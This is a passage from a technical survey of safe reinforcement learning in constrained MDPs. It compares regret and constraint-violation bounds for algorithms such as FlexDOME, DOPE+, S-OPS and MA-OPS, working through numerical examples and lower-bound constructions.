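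In the one-state example, the larger multiplier is 2/0.4 = 5. If the agent plays p = 0.5, its penalised value is 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0, so the gap to π⋆ is 0.4. If it plays p = 0.3, the multiplier is 0 and the gap is 0.1. An unsafe episode followed by an overly safe one therefore produces two positive gaps.

A jumping multiplier makes the penalised reward change abruptly between episodes. Stradi and colleagues handle this with a policy optimisation method that Luo, Wei and Lee designed in 2021 for rewards that an adversary may change in every episode. With m constraints and S states at each step, the leading terms are

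strong regret: Õ( (mH⁴S/ζ) √(AT) )

strong violation: Õ( mH⁴S √(AT) ).

The slack ζ does not appear in the violation bound because each unit of excess cost adds about 1/ζ to the gap, which cancels the 1/ζ in the regret of the policy updates. The agent still has to know ζ to set the multiplier. With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10 and one constraint, the violation bound improves on the trivial limit of 10 per episode only after about 500 million episodes, even if all hidden factors are 1. The theorem gives no guarantee for the final policy.

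A strong bound of order √T still allows a small violation in every episode. Müller and colleagues suggest lowering the limit slightly to prevent violations in most episodes. If the agent aims for b − T^(−1/4) instead of b, any episode that exceeds b must exceed the lower limit by at least T^(−1/4). The bound allows at most about √T/T^(−1/4) = T^(3/4) such episodes. For a million episodes, this lowers the limit by about 0.03 and allows at most about 3% of episodes to exceed b, again ignoring constants.

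### A safety margin that shrinks over time

FlexDOME, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps strong violation nearly constant. It combines regularisation with a safety margin Δ_t that shrinks as the agent learns. In episode t the agent works on the problem

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b − Δ_t,

with an entropy reward and a penalty on the multiplier, both of strength τ_t. After evaluating its policy on optimistic estimates, the agent makes one exponential policy update and one multiplier update:

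λ_{t+1} = (1 − η_t τ_t) λ_t + η_t (estimated cost − b + Δ_t), clipped to the interval from 0 to 4H/ζ.

The step size is η_t = t^(−5/6), the regularisation strength is τ_t = t^(−1/6), and the margin is a large constant times t^(−1/6), with a small logarithmic factor. With these settings, strong violation is Õ(1), so it grows no faster than a power of log T, and strong regret is Õ(T^(5/6)).

Let E_t be the error that remains because the current policy differs from the solution of the regularised problem. Zuo and colleagues prove that, once t is large enough,

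excess cost in episode t ≤ max{ 0, E_t + (4H/ζ) τ_t − Δ_t }

lost reward in episode t ≤ E_t + H log(A) τ_t + (H/ζ) Δ_t.

A larger margin therefore reduces violation but also lowers reward. The part of E_t that shrinks most slowly comes from estimating the model. Over t episodes, the estimation errors add up to about √t. The analysis weights them by about t^(−5/6), which gives t^(−1/3), and E_t contains the square root of this, t^(−1/6). The regularisation term also shrinks as t^(−1/6), so the margin must shrink no faster than t^(−1/6) and have a large enough constant factor. Summing t^(−1/6) over T episodes gives the regret rate, T^(5/6).

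Suppose instead that the errors are exactly t^(−1/6) and the margin is 2t^(−1/4). The margin exceeds the errors until episode 4,096 and is smaller afterwards. By episode one million, the error is 0.1 but the margin is only 0.063, and the bound on strong violation has reached about 36,000. A margin of 2t^(−1/6) would always exceed the errors and keep the bound at zero. Earlier primal-dual algorithms with safety margins, including one by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), had constant weak violation. That requires only that the margins cover the errors in total, whereas for strong violation, spare margin in one episode can't offset a shortfall in another.

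These inequalities hold only once Δ_t has fallen to ζ/2. Before then, the tightened problem may have no solution, and the proof assumes the largest possible violation, H, in every episode. The length of this early phase does not depend on T, so it adds only a constant to the bound, but that constant is enormous. For 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10, one constraint, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula gives a margin Δ_t of about 30,000 at episode one million, although no policy's constraint cost can exceed 10. The margin reaches ζ/2 only after about 10³⁵ episodes, so the theorem gives no useful limit on violation for any realistic run.

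Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 in their experiments to make it less conservative. With this smaller margin, FlexDOME kept violation close to zero on random problems with 20 states, while the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues and of Kitamura and colleagues oscillated and accumulated violation. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm. FlexDOME also oscillated when regularisation was removed. The experiments support combining a margin with regularisation, but with a far smaller margin than the theorem's.

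The algorithm takes the slack ζ as an input, because ζ determines both the margin and the largest multiplier. The agent does not need to know a safe policy. Any positive lower bound on ζ can replace ζ itself, but the margin is then larger.

A separate theorem covers the final policy. If the step size is of order ε³ and the regularisation and margin are both of order ε, then after about ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) updates the policy has a reward within order ε of the optimum and does not exceed the limit. These settings stay fixed during the run, whereas those used for the violation bound shrink.

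The table compares the strong guarantees. The fourth column gives the regret bound after a million episodes if all hidden factors are 1.

| Algorithm | Strong regret | Strong violation | Regret bound at T = 1,000,000 | Last-iterate guarantee | Known safe policy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (Efroni and colleagues) | Õ(√T) | Õ(√T) | 1,000 | not proved | no |
| Augmented Lagrangian (2023) | Õ(√T) | Õ(√T) | 1,000 | no | yes |
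| Müller and colleagues (2024) | Õ(T^0.93) | Õ(T^0.93) | 380,000 | yes | no |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Õ(T^(6/7)) | Õ(T^(6/7)) | 140,000 | yes | no |
| CPD-PO (Stradi and colleagues) | Õ(√T) | Õ(√T) | 1,000 | no | no |
| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | Õ(T^(5/6)) | Õ(1) | 100,000 | yes | no |

Zuo and colleagues say that changing the decay rates alone cannot bring FlexDOME's regret down to √T.

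### When the limit itself is unknown

An agent may have to learn the limit as well as the costs, as when a self-driving car enters a country with unfamiliar traffic rules. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) model this with stochastic thresholds, which are noisy observations of the limit that the agent averages over recent episodes. The agent can use a cautious or a generous estimate of the limit, and they prove weak regret and weak violation of Õ(√T). FlexDOME's guarantees also cover an unknown limit with a fixed mean, because the error in the estimated limit shrinks as 1/√t, faster than the t^(−1/6) that FlexDOME's margin already has to cover.

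### Tasks that never restart

Some tasks, such as controlling a wireless transmitter, have no episodes. The agent follows a single trajectory, and both reward and cost are long-run averages per step. Here T is the number of steps, and regret compares the rewards received with the best feasible average. Violation is the sum of the excess costs c(s_t, a_t) − b, which is a weak measure.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, achieve Õ(√T) for both quantities with a computationally efficient algorithm. They assume that the CMDP is weakly communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves. Earlier efficient algorithms with high-probability guarantees in this setting reached only T^(2/3), and earlier √T algorithms had to solve non-convex problems for which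 no efficient method is known.

Changing multipliers cause the difficulty. Each change alters the penalised reward and therefore the long-run values that the agent is trying to estimate. Yu and colleagues keep the reward function fixed and add the accumulated excess cost z to the state. If a step changes z to z′, the agent receives

r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where Φ is zero for negative z, rises quadratically until z = W, and then rises in a straight line with slope Λ. The slope of Φ acts as a price on cost that increases with past violation but never exceeds Λ, which keeps the modified rewards bounded. When the agent adds them up, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the total reward minus Φ at the final z. The agent can compute each change in z exactly, so it only has to learn the original transitions.

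In the one-state example, the total reward after T steps is 0.4T + z. Maximising the modified total therefore means maximising z − Φ(z). With Λ = 2 and W = 100, the slope of Φ reaches 1 at z = 50, so a planner that knows the model aims to finish with a total excess of about 50, regardless of how long the run is.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward and cost functions, the Slater slack, and how much the starting state can affect the total reward and cost of an optimal policy. It also assumes that some optimal policy is stationary and has the same average reward and cost from every starting state, which is not guaranteed in weakly communicating CMDPs. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, of order S²A·T^(5/2), which is about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations for 10 states, 5 actions and a million steps.

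## Can an agent obey the constraint in every episode while it learns?

An agent can obey the constraint in every episode, with high probability, if it starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. Most algorithms in the previous section start without one, so they can only limit how much violation builds up. The setting is the same as in that section.

### Why the agent needs a baseline

Suppose the agent knows that one of two actions has cost 1 and the other has cost 0, but not which. If it takes the left action with probability p, its expected cost is either p or 1 − p, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. With a limit of 0.4, every first policy is therefore unsafe in at least one of the two cases, although each case has a safe policy. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues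 that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both zero violation and regret that grows more slowly than T, even with a single state.

The usual extra assumption is that the agent has a baseline policy whose expected cost it knows to be at most c_b, where c_b is below the limit b. The baseline margin is d = b − c_b. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule-based driving controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps to strict speed limits.

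Playing the baseline forever would be safe, but its reward may be poor, and it may never visit the states the agent needs to learn about. The margin d lets the agent try other actions. Suppose the limit is 0.4, the baseline always takes an action with a known cost of 0, and a second, untried action costs at most 1. The agent can safely take the second action with probability 0.4 in the first episode. If early trials lower the upper estimate of its cost to 0.8, the permitted probability rises to 0.5. If the true cost is 0.5, the permitted probability approaches 0.8 with more trials.

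### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues' 2021 algorithm OptPess-LP is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. After n visits to a state-action pair at a given step, its pessimistic cost is

average observed cost + (1 + HS) β, with β = √(Z/n),

where Z is a logarithmic factor. One β covers the error in the observed cost. The rest covers the transitions, because each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by β, and a wrong next state can change the later cost by up to H. As long as these error bounds hold, a policy's pessimistic total is never below its true expected cost, so any policy with a pessimistic total of at most b is safe.

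Before each episode, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It updates its estimates with the data from all earlier episodes.
2. If the baseline's own pessimistic total is still b − d/2 or more, it plays the baseline.
3. Otherwise, it uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic total of at most b, and plays that policy.

Step 2 is necessary because at first no policy passes the test in step 3, not even the baseline. Once the baseline passes by some margin, policies close to it pass too, and the agent can gradually explore policies further from the baseline.

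The best feasible policy π⋆ may fail the test for a long time, and the optimism about rewards has to make up for this. Suppose its pessimistic total is b + e. A mixture that plays the baseline with probability w and π⋆ otherwise passes if w is at least e/(e + d/2). It can lose up to wH of reward, and it collects the bonus of π⋆ only with probability 1 − w. To make the mixture look at least as good as π⋆, the bonus must therefore be at least Hw/(1 − w) = 2He/d. The error bounds imply that e is at most 2(1 + HS)β, summed over the steps, so Liu and colleagues add 4H(1 + HS)β/d to the reward of each state-action pair, on top of the usual bonus for estimation errors. This is how 1/d enters the regret bound:

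Õ( (H³/d) √(S³AT) + H⁵S³A / min{d, d²} ).

The second term comes mostly from the episodes in which the agent plays only the baseline, and there can be very many of them. With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10, d = 1, δ = 0.05 and a billion planned episodes, Z is about 35. The pessimistic additions over an episode total 10 × 101 × √(35/n), which falls to d/2 only when n reaches about 140 million. The agent would play the baseline for roughly that many episodes even if the baseline took the same path every time.

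### OptPess-PrimalDual

The same paper's other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for an agent that knows some policy achieves a margin of d but does not know which one. The algorithm cannot guarantee zero violation, so Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the violation instead.

The agent uses optimistic estimates of both costs and rewards, and compensates with a safety margin ε_t that shrinks roughly as 1/√t. After each episode it updates the multiplier λ as usual, but with ε_t added to the excess cost. It then finds the best policy for the penalised reward, which takes much less computation than solving a linear program. Over T episodes, the errors in the estimated costs add up to at most about 8H²√(S³AT log T), while the margins add up to about 10H²√(S³AT log T). The margins exceed the errors by enough to offset the final value of λ as well, so the total excess cost stays below a constant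 however long the agent runs.

Bounded violation is much weaker than zero violation. The agent may exceed the limit in early episodes, when ε_t is so large that the tightened problem has no solution. The bound also covers only weak violation, so it does not rule out unsafe episodes later. Its constant is very large because the early phase lasts until ε_t falls to d/2, which takes about 200 billion episodes with the numbers used above.

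### DOPE and DOPE+

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches because its pessimism discouraged exploration too much. Their own algorithm, DOPE, also plays the baseline at first, but then chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition model consistent with the data. The policy's cost under that model may be lower than its true cost, but DOPE adds penalties to the estimated costs that cover the largest possible gap, so the policy is still safe.

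DOPE also has tighter error bounds. OptPess-LP allows an error of order 1/√n in each of the S next-state probabilities, which gives S/√n in total. DOPE allows an error of order √(P/n) for a next state with probability P, so unlikely states get smaller errors. The square roots of S probabilities add up to at most √S, so the total is at most of order √(S/n). This removes a factor of √S from the regret bound, which becomes Õ((H³/d) S√(AT)).

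In one of the simulations, a base station sent packets to a device by a fast or a slow service. The agent had to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service in at most half of the ten steps on average. Its baseline was the best policy for a limit one fifth as large. DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated the constraint, while an optimistic algorithm by Efroni and colleagues violated it heavily. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then as √T, but OptPess-LP had still not explored enough when DOPE's growth slowed. Less cautious baselines lowered DOPE's regret slightly.

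Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, corrected a small flaw in DOPE, whose penalties could grow as data came in, and removed a factor of √H from the regret. DOPE assumes that a wrong next state can change the later cost by H. Their algorithm, DOPE+, uses the variance of the later cost across possible next states. Bounding this variance by H² at each step would give H³ over an episode. But the variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of the episode's total cost, which is at most of order H² because the total lies between 0 and H. The regret is

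Õ( (H^2.5/d) S√(AT) + H⁵S³A/d² ).

The baseline phase also gets shorter. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on its length for the example above are 50 million episodes for OptPess-LP, 5 million for DOPE and 500,000 for DOPE+.

The constants offset part of this gain. The main penalty has a factor of 8√H in DOPE+ and 2H in the corrected DOPE, so it is smaller in DOPE+ only when episodes are longer than 16 steps. The DOPE+ penalty also contains a term of about 10⁴H²S²/n times a squared logarithm. Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a three-state problem with H = 30 over 200,000 episodes. Both had zero violation, and DOPE+ had lower regret. With the theorem's constants, the extra term alone would have exceeded 100,000 per step at the end of the run, so the agent would never have left the baseline. The experiment presumably used smaller constants.

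### S-OPS: mixing instead of waiting

S-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, has no waiting phase. It also allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Before each episode, the agent picks a candidate policy that meets the limit under optimistic estimates and may therefore be unsafe. It then uses pessimistic estimates to compute an upper bound w on the candidate's expected cost. If w is at most b, the agent plays the candidate. Otherwise it draws one of the two policies at random, follows it for the whole episode, and chooses the baseline with probability

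(w − b) / (w − c_b).

Suppose the cost limit is 10, the baseline's cost is at most 6, and the candidate's cost is at most 12. The agent plays the baseline with probability (12 − 10)/(12 − 6) = 1/3. Its expected cost is at most 6 × 1/3 + 12 × 2/3 = 10. With several constraints, the agent computes this probability for each and uses the largest.

The candidate's probability is d/(w − c_b), which is at least d/H because no policy can have a cost above H. The table shows the probabilities for H = 20.

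| Upper bound w on the candidate's cost | Probability of the baseline | Probability of the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (nothing known) | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 or less | 0 | 1 |

Even in the first episode, the agent tries an unknown policy with probability 0.29. Each trial provides data on the states and actions the policy uses, which tends to lower w and allow more trials. This takes longer with a weaker baseline. If the baseline's cost were 9.9 instead of 6, the agent would play it 95% of the time at w = 12.

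Stradi and colleagues proved a regret of order √T/min{d, d²}. Zuo and Stradi improved this to √T/d for the same algorithm by rearranging the mixing rule:

(probability of the baseline) × d = (probability of the candidate) × (w − b).

In the example, both sides equal 4/3. The agent loses at most H of reward in each episode it plays the baseline, so its expected loss from playing the baseline is at most H/d times the sum of the right-hand sides. That sum weights each candidate's uncertainty by how often the agent plays the candidate, which is also how often it collects data to reduce that uncertainty. This keeps the sum at order √T. The original proof bounded the uncertainty without this weight and had to divide by the smallest possible probability, d/H, which added a factor of 1/d when d is below 1.

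With S states at each step, the leading term of the S-OPS bound is (H³/d) S√(AT), the same as DOPE's, although S-OPS allows rewards to change. Li and colleagues use the same mixing rule to trade off several objectives, and their bound still contains the factor H²/d².

### Expected cost and realised cost

Zero violation, as defined earlier, limits only the expected cost of each episode's policy. In the example with w = 12, about two thirds of the episodes follow a candidate whose expected cost may be as high as 12. The policy still counts as safe because its expected cost is averaged over the random draw between the candidate and the baseline. So none of these algorithms can guarantee that a particular car journey stays within its limit.

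The guarantee can also fail, with probability at most δ. It requires error bounds to hold for all state-action pairs and all episodes at once. If any of them fails, the theorem gives no limit on how many episodes exceed b. Reducing δ widens the bounds slightly, because their width depends on δ only through a logarithm. In the OptPess-LP example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 widens them by about 9%.

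### Where does the baseline come from?

Requiring an agent to know a strictly safe policy and its cost is a strong assumption when the agent knows nothing else about its environment. Stradi and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. That holds for a parked car, but some applications, such as controlling an aircraft in flight, have no such policy.

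The agent does not need to know the baseline's exact cost. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound is enough, although a loose bound makes d smaller. If the agent knows only that the baseline is strictly safe, it can play the baseline repeatedly and measure its cost without violating the constraint. Li and colleagues stop measuring when the estimated margin is at least three times the possible error. With H = 20, a true margin of 4, a million planned episodes and δ = 0.05, this takes about 2,000 episodes. Adding the possible error to the measured cost then gives a valid upper bound and leaves the agent with roughly half the true margin or more.

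An agent that knows no safe policy can learn one if early violations are acceptable. CV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists. It first searches for one with two learning algorithms. One chooses policies that lower a weighted sum of the excess costs, while the other shifts the weight towards the constraint with the largest excess. The search ends when the policies played so far have, on average, satisfied every constraint by clearly more than the possible error. The agent then draws one of these policies at random as its baseline and runs S-OPS from there. With high probability, the baseline's margin is at least half the Slater slack ζ, and no violations occur after the search.

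Strong violation is therefore bounded by a constant, which improves on the weak guarantee of OptPess-PrimalDual, but the constant is of order 1/ζ⁴. With H = 10, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the paper's bound on the search length exceeds nine billion episodes, even without the terms for the two learning algorithms. Stradi and colleagues note that a learning algorithm with a slightly better regret bound would reduce the order to 1/ζ². The same terms would then come to about 96,000 episodes.

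The table shows how the bounds depend on T and the margins.

| Algorithm | What the agent must know | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a safe policy with margin d | √T/d + 1/min{d, d²} | zero |
| DOPE | a safe policy with margin d | √T/d | zero |
| DOPE+ | a safe policy with margin d | √T/d + 1/d² | zero |
| S-OPS | a safe policy with margin d | √T/d | zero |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | that some policy has margin d | √T/d + 1/d² | constant (weak) |
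| CV-OPS | that a strictly safe policy exists | √T/min{ζ, ζ²} + 1/ζ⁴ | constant (strong) |

Over a long run, CV-OPS can have a smaller regret bound than S-OPS if the known baseline is poor, because the CV-OPS bound depends on ζ and not on d. MA-OPS, which the next section covers, finds a better baseline without violating the constraint.

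## How much reward must be given up for safety during learning?

The zero-violation algorithms in the previous section have regret bounds of order √T/d, which are large if the baseline margin d is small. On some problems, any agent that obeys the constraint in every episode must incur regret of at least order √T/ζ + 1/(dζ), where ζ is the Slater slack, and a 2026 algorithm achieves this rate. Since ζ can be much larger than d, the regret required for safety can be far lower than √T/d.

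### How to prove a lower bound

A lower bound on regret for safe algorithms means that every such algorithm has at least the stated regret on at least one problem. The usual proof constructs two problems so similar that an algorithm cannot reliably tell them apart using data from T episodes. The algorithm therefore behaves almost identically in both, and behaviour that suits one problem performs poorly in the other.

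Two unconstrained problems can differ in which of two actions has a mean reward higher by ε. An agent needs about 1/ε² trials to learn which action is better. If ε is 1/√T, T episodes are barely enough, and the agent loses about εT = √T in total reward. The same loss can occur in CMDPs, because their constraints may never bind.

For constrained problems, Stradi and colleagues use a bandit, a problem with one state and one step per episode. The limit is 1/2, and the agent knows the rewards but not the costs.

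| Action | Reward | Expected cost, strict problem | Expected cost, lenient problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 |
| Safe | 0 | 1/2 − ζ | 1/2 − ζ |

In the lenient problem, the best policy always takes the risky action. In the strict problem, the risky action exceeds the limit by ε and the safe action stays below it by ζ, so the agent must take the safe action with probability at least ε/(ε + ζ). Zuo and Stradi set ε = 1/(8√T). For any event, its probabilities in the two problems then differ by less than 1/4. An agent that is almost certain to be safe in the strict problem will therefore usually be just as cautious in the lenient one, where its caution loses

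(T/2) · ε/(ε + ζ) ≈ √T/(16ζ).

The next table uses T = 10,000, so ε = 0.00125.

| Slack ζ | Required probability of the safe action | Regret in the lenient problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 62 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 556 |

As in the sample-complexity lower bound for strict feasibility, each use of the safe action offsets an excess of only ζ, so an undetectable error of ε in the cost causes a reward loss of about ε/ζ.

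### Bounds for constrained bandits

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, gave an algorithm for bandits with regret Õ(√(AT)/d) and zero violation. They also proved that no safe algorithm can have regret of a lower order than

max( √(AT), 1/d² ).

The first term comes from ordinary bandits, and the second from an action whose cost is either 2d above the limit or d below it. If the cost is below the limit, every near-optimal policy uses the action often. If it is above, another action has the same cost and twice the reward, so each trial loses a fixed amount of reward. The agent needs about 1/d² trials to tell which case holds.

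The 1/d² term exceeds √T only when d is below T^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million episodes. In simulations with four actions, Pacchiano and colleagues kept the baseline's cost at zero and lowered the limit, and regret grew as the margin between the two shrank.

An extended version, *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024), multiplies the 1/d² term by 1 − r₀, where r₀ is the baseline's reward. An agent with a good baseline loses little by staying with it. If the baseline is poor and d is about 1/√T, regret must grow in proportion to T, so the agent cannot usefully learn. The paper left open whether the 1/d² dependence was optimal.

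As Zuo and Stradi point out, the baseline in this construction already has the largest possible margin, so d = ζ. The bound √T/ζ is therefore at least 1/d² whenever T is at least 1/d². The construction does not cover the case where the agent starts with a poor baseline but much safer policies exist.

### How much violation removes the slack?

Stradi and colleagues proved the √T/ζ bound not only for zero violation but for any algorithm whose strong violation grows more slowly than √T. In the strict problem, let V be the total violation the agent allows itself. Over T episodes, its probabilities of taking the safe action must add up to at least

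(εT − V) / (ε + ζ).

Here εT is √T/8. If V is much smaller than this, the agent must be almost as cautious as before. If V is at least √T/8, it can take the risky action every time, and the argument no longer gives a lower bound.

If violation of order √T is allowed, the regret need not depend on the slack. The same paper's SV-OPS algorithm plays the optimistic candidate policy of S-OPS without mixing in a baseline. Its regret and strong violation are both Õ(H²S√(AT)), where S is the number of states at each step, even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. It requires a feasible policy to exist, but not a strictly feasible one. CPD-PO, also by Stradi and colleagues, allows strong violation of the same order in T, so the 1/ζ in its regret bound comes from its method or analysis, not from this lower bound.

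### MA-OPS: finding a better baseline safely

S-OPS uses the same baseline throughout, so d affects its regret for the whole run. Genalti and colleagues had already achieved √T/ζ for bandits in 2025, but their main analysis assumes that the agent knows a policy with the largest margin. MA-OPS, by Zuo and Stradi, starts with any strictly safe policy and does not need to know ζ. It ignores rewards at first and searches for a policy with a larger margin:

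1. The agent finds the policy with the largest margin under optimistic estimates of costs and transitions. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least ζ.
2. It computes a pessimistic margin for the same policy, which the true margin is unlikely to fall below.
3. If the known margin d is at least half the optimistic margin, the agent keeps its original baseline. If the pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic one, the new policy becomes the baseline. In either case the search ends, and the baseline's margin is at least ζ/2.
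4. Otherwise the agent mixes the new policy with the original baseline, using the rule from S-OPS, so that every episode is safe. After an episode in which it follows the new policy, it updates its estimates and returns to step 1.

When the search ends, the agent runs S-OPS with the chosen baseline, starting its estimates afresh.

The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic margins limits how long the search lasts. If we ignore constants and the size of the problem, the gaps over n trials of new policies add up to at most about √n. The search continues only while the gap exceeds ζ/2, so nζ/2 is at most about √n, and n is at most about 4/ζ².

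Most of the search consists of baseline episodes between these trials. If a new policy may exceed the limit by 0.2 and d = 0.01, the agent plays the baseline 20 times on average for each trial. If better estimates reduce the possible excess to 0.02, it plays the baseline only twice. The number of baseline episodes per trial is at most the possible excess divided by d, and these excesses add up to about 1/ζ, so the whole search takes about 1/(dζ) episodes. Assuming the longest possible wait before every trial would give 1/(dζ²).

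The search also helps when d is small only because the agent's bound on the baseline's cost is loose. If the true margin is 0.3 but the agent can be sure of only 0.01, the search can find a better baseline or obtain a tighter estimate for a similar policy.

### Why both terms are necessary

The regret of MA-OPS is Õ(√T/ζ + 1/(dζ)), where the first term comes from running S-OPS with the new baseline and the second from the search. Zuo and Stradi prove a matching lower bound for d ≤ ζ ≤ 1/8 and T at least 1/(dζ). Their construction uses only one state, one step and three actions.

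The argument for √T/ζ uses the strict and lenient problems, with a baseline of margin d as a third action. The argument for 1/(dζ) uses a baseline with reward 0 and cost 1/2 − d, and two actions, left and right, that each have reward 1. One of these two actions has cost 1/2 − ζ and the other has cost 1/2 + 2ζ, but the agent does not know which is which. If it did, it could take the lower-cost action every time.

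Until it finds out, its policy must be safe in both cases. Let p be the total probability of going left or right. The policy's costs in the two cases add up to 1 − 2d + (ζ + 2d)p, which must be at most 1, so

p ≤ 2d/(ζ + 2d).

With d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, the agent can go left or right in at most one episode in six. It needs on the order of 1/ζ² observations of these actions and gets at most about 2d/ζ per episode, so learning takes on the order of 1/(dζ) episodes. If d is at most ζ/4, the agent loses at least 2/3 of a unit of reward in each of these episodes.

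The constants in the lower bound are small. For this example, the proof guarantees regret of at least 1/1,152 times 1/(dζ), which is about 1 with these numbers. The theorem therefore shows how regret depends on the margins but gives a weak estimate of the loss in a particular problem.

### Comparing the bounds

The table compares the rates for a million episodes and ζ = 0.5, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

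| Baseline margin d | S-OPS: √T/d | Learning term: √T/ζ | Search term: 1/(dζ) | MA-OPS: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 2,004 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 2,020 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

At d = 0.01, the bound falls from 100,000 to 2,200. The search term exceeds the learning term only when T is below 1/d², so a poor baseline matters mostly in short runs.

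The omitted factors change the picture. With S states at each step, the full bound is

Õ( H³S√(AT)/ζ + H⁵S³A/(dζ) ).

With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10, d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.5, the bound on the search alone is about a billion episodes, even without constants and logarithms. For problems of this size, the improvement at a million episodes is therefore only a comparison of rates. The leading term for DOPE+ is H^2.5·S√(AT)/d, so MA-OPS has a smaller one only if ζ is more than √H times d.

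Measuring margins over a whole episode can also make comparisons misleading. Suppose H = 100 and d = 5. Then 1/d = 0.2 and 1/d² = 0.04, so a quadratic dependence appears better than a linear one. But the margin is only 0.05 as a share of the largest possible cost, which makes the linear factor 20 and the quadratic factor 400. Zuo and Stradi therefore recommend dividing costs and limits by H before comparing CMDP bounds with bandit bounds. In these units, their improved bound for S-OPS replaces a factor of H·(H/d)² with H·(H/d) when d is below 1.

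### What remains open

The best dependence on states, actions and horizon is unknown. The lower bound for MA-OPS is for a single state and step, so it contains none of these factors. A possible answer comes from the sample-complexity bound for strict feasibility, which is SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) episodes. A safe learner with regret R over T episodes yields a feasible mixture policy whose average loss is R/T, so this bound corresponds to regret of order H^2.5·√(SAT)/ζ. The leading term of the MA-OPS regret bound is larger by a factor of √(HS).

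The full trade-off between regret and violation is also unknown for CMDPs. Existing algorithms achieve separate points on it, such as CV-OPS with constant strong violation and SV-OPS with violation of order √T. In the strict and lenient problems, the lower bound on regret falls linearly as V rises from 0 to √T/8, but no known algorithm for CMDPs matches the bound over this whole range.

More is known for bandits. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, study a platform that recommends films and must guarantee each provider a minimum average revenue. Their optimistic algorithm has regret that grows only as a power of log T, with strong violation of order √T. Their pessimistic algorithm reverses the two rates. Both results are for a problem whose constants do not change with T, so they do not contradict the √T/ζ bound,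 which relies on hard problems that become more alike as T grows. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also prove that the dependence on T cannot be improved in general.

*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) gives an explicit trade-off for a related problem without states. If cumulative violation is at most V and the noise in the observed constraint values has standard deviation σ, regret on some problem is at least

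(T/4) · exp( −4V²/(σ²T) ).

With a million rounds and σ = 1, this lower bound on regret is about 240,000 for a violation budget of V = 100, 4,600 for V = 1,000 and 0.03 for V = 2,000. If the budget is a fixed multiple of √T, regret must therefore grow in proportion to T, but a slightly larger budget removes the bound almost entirely. One of the two problems in the proof has no slack. SV-OPS is consistent with this result because its violation bound contains an extra factor of √(log T), hidden by the Õ notation, that is enough to make the exponential negligible.

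These trade-offs need not be smooth. For a platform that sets prices between buyers and sellers, *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* (2025) finds a lower bound on regret that stops falling once the permitted budget violation exceeds T^(6/7). The trade-offs also depend on how the constraints arise. If an adversary chooses them, it can be impossible to keep both regret and violation growing slowly, as a later section explains.

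## What can be guaranteed when the constraint applies at every step?

A limit on expected total cost gives little protection in any single episode. Suppose a policy has a total cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 100 in the other 1%. Its expected cost is 1, so an agent that always follows it has zero violation under a limit of 1. Yet over 10,000 episodes, about 100 will have a cost of 100 times the limit. If costs are never negative, an expected total cost of at most b guarantees only that the total is x or more with probability at most b/x.

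Lowering the limit on expected cost is a poor way to prevent high-cost runs. To guarantee that at most one run in 100 reaches a cost of 1, a designer would have to lower the limit to 0.01. That would rule out a policy that costs exactly 0.5 in every run, even though that policy is always safe. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the reward lost through such tightening can be arbitrarily large.

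A designer can instead set a budget for every run, limit the probability that a run exceeds its budget, or limit the cost of every action.

### A budget for every run

An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within a budget b with probability 1. An anytime constraint requires the same of the running total at every step. The two differ when costs can be negative. For example, a car that refuels on the way must not run out of fuel before it reaches the filling station.

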